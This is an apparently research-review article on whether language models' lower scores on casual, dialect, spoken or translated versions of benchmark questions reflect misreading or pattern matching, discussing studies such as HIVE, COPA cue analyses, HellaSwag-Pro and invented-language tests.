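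Casual speech also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 1.6 on MMLU-Pro. The results varied widely between models and runs, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 3.3 points, so the MMLU-Pro loss in particular is uncertain. The models also had little accuracy to lose on MMLU-Pro, since they scored only 32.6% on the written questions and guessing among ten options gives 10%. The 1.6-point loss is about 7% of the 22.6 points they scored above guessing, close to the 8% of their accuracy that they lost on GSM8K.

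None of the six benchmarks is a standard test of common sense, and their results make it hard to predict how casual speech would affect scores on one. COPA is multiple choice, like the tests on which casual speech lowered scores by the fewest points. Its premises are also single short sentences, so there are few facts for a model to attach to the wrong thing. But one misread word can decide a COPA item, whereas a long word problem may give the same information twice.

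### Repeat runs and memorised items

When Hu and colleagues repeated the written questions unchanged, 7.5% of the answers flipped because of how the hardware processes several questions at once. This can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the last digits of the results. When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

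In a run of 200 questions, a 7.5% flip rate means 15 flipped answers. If each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the score will typically move by about two points (√15 ≈ 3.9 questions). Results for harmless changes, such as leaving out a space, vary between runs by roughly that amount. HIVE's averages are steadier because each combines 25 runs, five for each model. Many of the dialect studies ran each model only once, so differences of one or two points on small tests could easily be due to chance.

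Some of the loss in VialectBench and ReDial could come from models no longer recognising memorised questions. HIVE tests this with GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and GSM1k, which consists of newly written problems. The average loss over the six spoken forms was 9.0 points on GSM8K, 8.8 on GSM-Symbolic and 7.1 on GSM1k.

About 79% of the loss therefore remains on problems that other people wrote from scratch. For casual speech alone, the share is 89% (5.1 points out of 5.7). Memorised problems may explain some of the rest, but the models' accuracy also had less room to fall on GSM1k, where it started almost seven points lower. Memorisation is evidently not the main reason that these models do worse on spoken mathematics problems. GSM-Symbolic is weaker evidence for this, because a model that has memorised the steps of a GSM8K problem can reuse them with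 new numbers.

### Fine-tuning and extended thinking

Hu and colleagues tried to train the loss away in Llama-3.1-8B. They collected the model's own correct answers to written questions, then trained it to give the same answers to the spoken versions. They did this by adding a small set of adjustable weights and leaving the rest of the model fixed. These are the scores on questions kept out of the training, in per cent:

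| | Written | Casual speech | Prepared speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| Strong training | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Gentle training | 60.3 | 56.5 | 58.5 |

Strong training closed the gap between written and casual questions mostly by making the model worse at written ones. Its score on casual speech rose 1.1 points, while its score on written questions fell 2.9. Gentle training did not help with either kind of speech. Training on dialect text in *DiaLLM* had a similar effect on Llama. Hu and colleagues tested only one model and a few settings, so more thorough training might still work.

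Extended thinking, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, worked well against typing errors. Hu and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems. Thinking raised the score on the written problems from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table gives the points lost relative to those scores:

| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
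| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed dictation | 27.0 | 33.5 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Neighbouring keys hit | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Letters replaced at random | 7.3 | about 0 |

Thinking reduced the loss from casual speech by only one or two problems, too few to be meaningful. Even the remaining loss of 5.5 points, or nine problems, would be statistically significant only if at most 21 answers in all changed between right and wrong. Thinking did raise the casual-speech score from 72.3% to 82.9%, which is higher than Qwen3-8B's score on written problems without thinking. But it helped about as much on written problems, so the gap remained.

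Hu and colleagues argue that thinking helps only when the original tokens survive. The table doesn't fit this explanation well, because replacing letters at random destroys tokens, and thinking made up for it completely. The result for compressed dictation is easier to explain, because thinking can't recover the original answer if compression has dropped a fact or changed the question. The meaning check rejected 27% of the compressed questions across the six benchmarks, so even a perfect model would lose many points on them.

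### Recorded speech

HIVE does not test the effect of mishearing, because its spoken questions were never audio. Hu and colleagues decided against using a synthetic voice because they consider it too clear to produce realistic errors. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) supports this view. Jung and Choi turned 1,500 Korean questions into synthetic speech and had a program transcribe it. Four models scored at most about one point lower on the transcripts than on the original text. Scores dropped substantially only with heavy background noise, and telling the models that the transcript might contain errors did not help.

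Results can differ greatly between human and synthetic speech. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, asked 214 written questions about passages available both as human recordings and as synthetic speech. The passages did not contain answers to 126 of the questions, so a system should have declined to answer them. A system that transcribed the audio first wrongly answered 11.1% of these with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with the human readers. Testing with synthetic speech alone would have made the system seem good at recognising unanswerable questions.

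To measure how much worse a model answers spoken questions, a study needs typed and recorded versions of the same questions. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) has both for 2,001 quiz questions taken from videos in Telugu, a language of southern India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.63 on a five-point scale when it read the questions and 3.28 when it heard them. Its answers to the spoken versions were worse on 21.2% of the questions and better on 13.1%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. When it heard a question about the state fruit of Telangana, Gemini named a festival, because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound similar.

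Gemini did better (3.40) when it read automatic transcripts, even though about 30% of their words were wrong. Gemini also graded the answers, but on a sample of them its grades agreed fairly well with those of native speakers. The quiz tests knowledge of facts and requires little reasoning.

Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Do What I Say*, compared typed and recorded instructions in 11 languages, for tasks such as translating or summarising. Two small open models did better with typed instructions whenever they had to answer in text. On English questions about recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 27.9 with typed instructions and 27.1 with recorded ones on a measure of similarity to the correct answer, while Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 36.5 to 11.2. Züfle and colleagues also report that informal instructions were consistently among the hardest, although Qwen2.5-Omni did slightly better on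 the English questions about recordings with informal instructions than with detailed or short ones.

Stronger models may lose less accuracy when questions are spoken. For *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) recorded unscripted conversations in which people change their minds mid-sentence, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." Gemini 3 Pro passed 55.6% of 385 conversations when given the recordings and 56.6% when a synthetic voice read the same words. It did worse with only a transcript, passing 49.9%. The paper has no typed version for comparison, and people would be unlikely to correct themselves this way when typing.

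*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested newer models on neutral and frustrated versions of questions. Of the eight models tested on MMLU-Pro, only Gemini 3.8 scored clearly lower with frustrated wording, by 4.7 points. A frustrated tone of voice had no clear effect on any of them. The margins of error were several points in each direction, too wide to detect a loss as small as the 1.6 points HIVE found for casual speech on the same benchmark.

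Spoken commonsense tests exist. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) used one synthetic voice to read out several benchmarks, including StoryCloze, in which a model chooses the sensible ending of a short story. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) used a language model to reword PIQA and a test of social common sense for speech, and a synthetic voice to read them out. Neither paper used recordings of people asking the questions.

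## Whether an accuracy gap shows pattern matching

If a model does worse when a question is in everyday language, it is tempting to conclude that it matches patterns instead of reasoning. The argument goes like this:

1. The two versions of a question have the same meaning and the same answer.
2. People do equally well on both.
3. The model does worse on the colloquial version.
4. The model's answers therefore depend on the wording as well as the meaning.
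5. A system that reasoned about the situation would depend only on the meaning, so the model is matching patterns.

If the pairs are fair, the argument holds up to the fourth step. The last step doesn't follow, because anyone has to understand the description of a situation before they can reason about it. GPT-4 read the Chakavian word for "bug" as "treasure" and chose an answer that would have been sensible if the word had meant that. A tourist who learned Croatian at school might have made the same mistake, despite being able to reason about the situation once they understood it.

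It also matters which people do equally well. If a Slovenian from another region struggles with the Cerkno items, that doesn't show that they can't reason, and much the same is true of a model trained on very little Cerkno text.

Some of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys hundreds of studies and counts answers that change under minor rewording as a type of reasoning failure. Its definition covers any answer that departs significantly from logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness, so a wrong answer caused by a misread dialect word would qualify. This definition is reasonable for cataloguing failures, but it doesn't help explain why they happen.

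### Three explanations and what they predict

At least three things could produce a gap, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction | A case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the words | Glosses, examples or training in the dialect close the gap | Ten unsolved dialect items raised GPT-4's Cerkno score by 14 points, and Latxa lost only about one point in Western Basque (on a version it wrote itself) |
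| The model has memorised the standard items | The gap shrinks on new items | About 89% of the loss from casual speech remained on newly written mathematics problems |
| The model's reasoning is tied to the wording | The gap remains after the model has correctly restated the question | Models still did worse on AAVE items when told to rephrase them first, but some of the rephrasings were wrong |

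All of these explanations can apply to one model, even on one test. A model might misread 20 items, recall the published answers to another 10, and get a few more wrong for no identifiable reason. If examples close half the gap, unknown words probably account for a good part of it, but the other half remains unexplained.

Two of the predictions also overlap, because a model that doesn't know the dialect words and a pure pattern matcher would both do better after a question is translated into the standard language. Translation explains the words, but it also restores the familiar wording. Glosses of single words are more informative because they leave most of the sentence in dialect.

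### Supplying a correct translation

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether misunderstanding causes a gap, although it compares different languages rather than colloquial and standard forms of one language, and uses mathematics and science questions. Its main model is Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model reasons mostly in English whatever language the question is in, so it has to translate questions in other languages first.

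The researchers did this step for the model. They began its reasoning with the words "I understand the question as:", followed by a correct English translation, and let it continue from there. These are the scores on 125 easy mathematics problems, averaged over three runs:

| Language of the question | Without the translation (%) | With the translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 95.2 |
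| German | 88.0 | 89.6 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 87.7 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 |

Once the model had the translation, the gap between English and Swahili fell from 67.2 points to 7.2. On the hardest set of problems, where the model got only about half the English questions right, the gap fell from 25.1 points to 4.5, so harder reasoning did not leave a bigger gap.

In one failure reported by Kang and colleagues, the model wrote "This is confusing" while reasoning about a Swahili problem involving oranges, then ignored the condition that one orange was bad. Across ten languages and five models, accuracy on the easy problems correlated strongly (0.95) with how well the model translated each language into English.

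This is strong evidence that the trouble starts before the model gets to the mathematics. But the translation gave the model familiar English wording, so the result can't show whether the model then reasoned or matched patterns in English. Kang and colleagues infer by subtraction that the remaining gap comes from reasoning, but it could have other causes, such as the original question, which was still in the prompt. Even with the translation, German kept a gap of 5.6 points, almost as large as Swahili's, so the remaining gap seems to have little to do with how well the model knows the language.

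This has a practical use even if the theory stays unsettled. Kang and colleagues trained a detector to predict when the model had misunderstood a question, and supplied a translation only then. Translating about 20% of the questions raised average accuracy over the ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating all of them raised it to 89.4%. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) replaces the separate detector by training the model itself to call a translation program when its reasoning is unreliable. A similar method might work for dialects if there were a program that translated them well.

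### Scoring the restatement and the answer separately

A better experiment would test, for each item, whether the model understood the question and whether it answered correctly. The model would get each item in three separate sessions, one to answer the standard version, one to answer the dialect version, and one only to restate the dialect version in the standard language. People who speak both varieties would then mark each restatement right or wrong without seeing the model's answers.

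Here are two invented models with the same accuracy gap. Both restated 400 of 500 dialect items correctly:

| 500 pairs | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctly restated (400)** | | |
| Right in the standard version | 360 | 360 |
| Right in the dialect version | 360 | 328 |
| **Wrongly restated (100)** | | |
| Right in the standard version | 90 | 90 |
| Right in the dialect version | 50 | 82 |
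| **Accuracy gap** | 8 points | 8 points |

Model C loses nothing on the items it can restate, so its whole gap comes from misreading. Model D loses 8% of the items it can restate and 8% of those it can't, so misreading can't explain its gap. A result like D's would be evidence that reasoning depends on wording.

A few details would decide whether such a result could be trusted:

- *New items.* A model that has memorised COPA could "restate" a dialect item by reciting the published standard version, without understanding much of the dialect.
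- *The right comparison.* The items that a model restates correctly will tend to be the easier ones. Its dialect score on them has to be set against its standard score on the same items, as in the table, and not against its overall score.
- *Separate sessions.* If the restatement is in the prompt when the model answers, the model can work from the standard wording and ignore the dialect.
- *Enough items.* If 10% of the answers flip, 400 correctly restated items are enough to detect a gap of about 5.4 points, by *PolyRoute*'s rule of thumb. GPT-5.5's gap of about 3 points on ReDial would need well over 1,000.

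A drawback of separate sessions is that a model may read a sentence more carefully when asked to restate it than when it only has to pick an answer. Model D might then restate an item correctly in one session and misread it in the other. Asking short questions about the premise ("What did she find in her cereal?") in the same session, after the model has answered, would partly check for this.

None of the dialect studies has done the whole experiment. In their rephrasing test on AAVE, Lin and colleagues had the model restate and answer each question in one step, and scored only the answers. Kang and colleagues gave the model a translation of each question instead of scoring its own restatement, and judged whether it had understood the question by how its answers changed with the translation.

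### Equal scores and superficial cues in COPA

Equal accuracy on both forms doesn't prove that a model reasons, since the same shortcut may work in both. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its owner. Hans would presumably have done just as well with questions in dialect, since he could have used the same cues.

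COPA itself contains cues of this kind. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, trained RoBERTa on only the two alternatives from each COPA item, without the premise. Nobody should be able to do better than guess this way, since a reader can't judge whether "It was opening day for the movie" is the right answer without knowing what it is supposed to explain. RoBERTa still got 59.6% of the test items right.

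Part of the reason is that some common words appear more often in correct alternatives than in wrong ones. In 106 of the 500 training items, only one of the two alternatives contains the word "a", and that alternative is correct 57.5% of the time. An alternative with "was" is correct 61.8% of the time, and one with "the" 38.8%. A model can learn these habits of the test's writers without learning anything about causes.

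Kavumba and colleagues then split the 500 test items in two. The model without premises had got 190 of them right in all three of its runs, so these probably contain cues (although it will have guessed some of them correctly). To remove the cues from the training items, the researchers had people write a second premise for each one, which made the wrong alternative correct:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
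|---|---|---|
| Premise | The stain came out of the shirt | The shirt did not have a hole anymore |
| I bleached the shirt | Correct | Wrong |
| I patched the shirt | Wrong | Correct |

Every alternative is now correct once and wrong once, so the words in the alternatives are no help by themselves. These are the scores of BERT and RoBERTa after each kind of training, in per cent:

| | Items with cues (190) | Other items (310) |
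|---|---|---|
| BERT, original items | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT, with mirrored items | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, original items | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa, with mirrored items | 88.9 | 89.0 |

BERT evidently used the cues when they were present, but without them it did about as well as before on the other items, so it had learned more than the cues. RoBERTa relied on them much less. Both models learned the cues from hundreds of solved items. A chatbot given a COPA question without examples has less chance to learn them, unless the solved items were in its training data.

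Mirrored items don't rule out every shortcut. "Stain" goes with "bleached" and "hole" goes with "patched", so a model that only connects related words would get both items right. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) tested for such connections by shuffling the words within each alternative, and RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time on average. The paper treats this as evidence of superficial cues, but people would probably do quite well on the shuffled items too, since a string like "Movie day the it for was opening" is still fairly easy to understand.

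Some cues are lost in a dialect version of a test, and others survive. Slovenian, Croatian and Serbian have no word for "a", so that cue disappears in translation. The link between a stain and bleach survives in any variety as long as the model knows both words. A model could therefore get the same score on the standard and dialect versions by using the same word associations in both. It could also have a gap only because the rewriting removed a cue, and that gap would be evidence of pattern matching. Splitting a dialect test into items with and without cues, as Kavumba and colleagues did with COPA, would show whether the gap is mostly on the items with cues.

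Many of these items may also not require reasoning from anyone. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, where each step depends on the results so far. It distinguishes this from memorisation, which survives only small changes of wording, and from what it calls comprehension, which consists of learned associations and survives paraphrase. Its example of comprehension is a commonsense question about Sammy, who "wanted to go to where the people were". The association with "people" is enough to find the answer, "populated areas".

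By these definitions, if a model gives the same answers in both forms, this shows only that it is not just reciting. Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to judge the written steps as well as the final answer, though a COPA item may have only one step to judge.

### Reworded and negated questions

Some researchers draw much firmer conclusions from how models handle changed questions. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) changed 1,600 English and Chinese commonsense questions in seven ways and tested 41 models. Every model did worse on the changed questions than on the originals, while people did about equally well on both. GPT-4o's accuracy in English fell from 88.6% to 70.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that current models "lack a true understanding of the commonsense knowledge".

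Their test has something that most dialect tests lack, namely human scores on both versions (95.6% and 96.0% in English, from three people who answered a small sample). But only one of the seven changes keeps the question the same and just rewords it. The rest ask for something else, such as the reason for an action or the right order of the sentences. These are the results of one large open model, Qwen2.5-72B, on the English questions. It scored 72% on the originals when it had to pick the most probable ending:

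| Change to the question | Most probable answer (%) | With examples and step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 86 | 92 |
| Asks for the reason | 67 | 91 |
| Asks for the order of the sentences | 71 | 81 |
| No ending fits | 43 | 59 |
| Situation altered so that another ending fits | 34 | 58 |
| Asks what happened before | 30 | 67 |
| Negated | 5 | 80 |

If the model had only memorised how the questions were phrased, rewording them should have lowered its score, but the score rose by 14 points. Qwen-Max, a related model, reworded only the correct ending, which may then have read more smoothly than the wrong ones. In the Chinese test, where Qwen-Max had also written the original endings, the score hardly changed (71% to 69%). So the rise was probably not due to the reworded questions being easier to understand.

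The 5% on negated questions is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the scoring method may explain it. For the middle column of the table, the program did not ask the model to answer the question but took whichever ending the model rated the most probable text. In one question, a woman grasps a barbell, and the text continues "The lady will not". The ending marked correct is the absurd one, "swings and lands in her arms", because that is what she is least likely to do. But people seldom write that someone will not do something absurd; they are more likely to write that she will not lift the weight, when a reader might have expected her to. A good model of English should therefore rate the absurd ending improbable and get such questions wrong.

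The same model got 80% of the negated questions right when it was given three solved examples and room to reason. It must have known that people lift barbells, but it needed to be told what the question required.

Some of the questions are also doubtful. In another version, the woman changes her mind, and the sentence to complete is "Instead of lifting the barbell, she". The answer marked correct is the same, "swings and lands in her arms", though "pulls the barbell forward" seems at least as good.

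GPT-4o's 18-point drop is harder to explain away, since GPT-4o did answer the questions directly. The drop suggests that how well a model can use a piece of knowledge depends on the form of the task. Whether that counts as a lack of understanding depends partly on how understanding is defined. Li and colleagues note that they did not investigate the causes.

### The same puzzles in English and Chinese

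*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) bases its argument on a translation of its test, which has 100 short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In one, someone's boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the question is whether to walk there or sail. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock.

Tang tested eight models on the puzzles in English and in Chinese. Most scored 2 to 8 points lower in Chinese, which Tang reads as confirming that the failures are "reasoning deficits rather than language-specific artifacts". The idea is that if a quirk of English phrasing had caused the failures, translating the puzzles would have prevented them.

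The scores don't establish that the models rely on pattern matching. Five of the eight models lost between 2.7 and 8.3 points, two hardly changed, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 6.0. If a fifth of the answers flip, a test with 100 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its reported totals correspond to three. It reports no human scores in either language.

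Averages can't show whether the models failed the same puzzles in both languages. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 22.7% of the time in English and 16.7% in Chinese, and those errors could all have been on different puzzles. If a model failed the boat puzzle in both languages, that would be some evidence that a quirk of English didn't cause the failure. The drop in error rate from English to Chinese may itself be evidence that language matters.

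The wrong answers are stronger evidence of pattern matching than the translation is. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got every puzzle like the boat one wrong in English. Someone who didn't understand the words would guess, and would be right about half the time. To get them all wrong, a model must consistently prefer walking, presumably because walking is usually the right advice for short distances. There were only five puzzles of this kind, but the result looks like the pattern matching that Tang describes. Because "close by" goes with "walk" in Chinese as well as English, a model could make the same mistake in both languages and show no accuracy gap.

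### Instructions for invented languages

Other researchers argue that models do work with meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that language models can only reuse superficial patterns from their training text. They described invented languages to five models in plain English, without any examples, and asked the models to use these languages. They designed the rules so that familiar patterns would lead to wrong answers.

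In one set of tasks, the models wrote short stories, and some prompts listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as *qw*. When GPT-4o had to write an ordinary English story despite the list, about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its story were from the list. When the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the figure was 57%. So GPT-4o wasn't just echoing the prompt. The evidence was weakest for Llama, which had no training in following instructions and whose stories did not clearly differ between the two conditions.

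The translation tasks are a stricter test. In one of them, the endings *-qw*, *-jx* and *-kz* mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copies the endings unchanged will get every tense wrong. The model has to apply about 15 such rules at once. All five models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and Qwen3 sometimes produced it exactly when it could think first.

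It is hard to see how a model could do that by repeating common sequences of letters. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. They claim to have shown that some models can form abstractions based on meaning, but they explicitly do not claim that models understand or reason as people do.

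That is enough to refute the view that models can only match surface patterns. It doesn't show what a model does with a COPA item, where a shortcut usually works. Applying stated rules is also different from supplying an unstated fact, such as why tickets sell out.

The result most relevant to the accuracy gap is that performance fell when the symbols became less familiar. A harder version of the translation task used mostly digits and punctuation instead of letters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with thinking scored 0.65 on it, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and Llama and another open model, OLMo, scored zero. GPT-4o had done well on the version with letters. The harder version also had about two more rules, and nobody has tested people on either version, so the unfamiliar symbols may not account for the whole difference. But the same model can apparently follow abstract rules in one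 notation and fail almost completely in another. A model could therefore use meaning, at least when the words are familiar, and still score much lower on dialect than on standard language.
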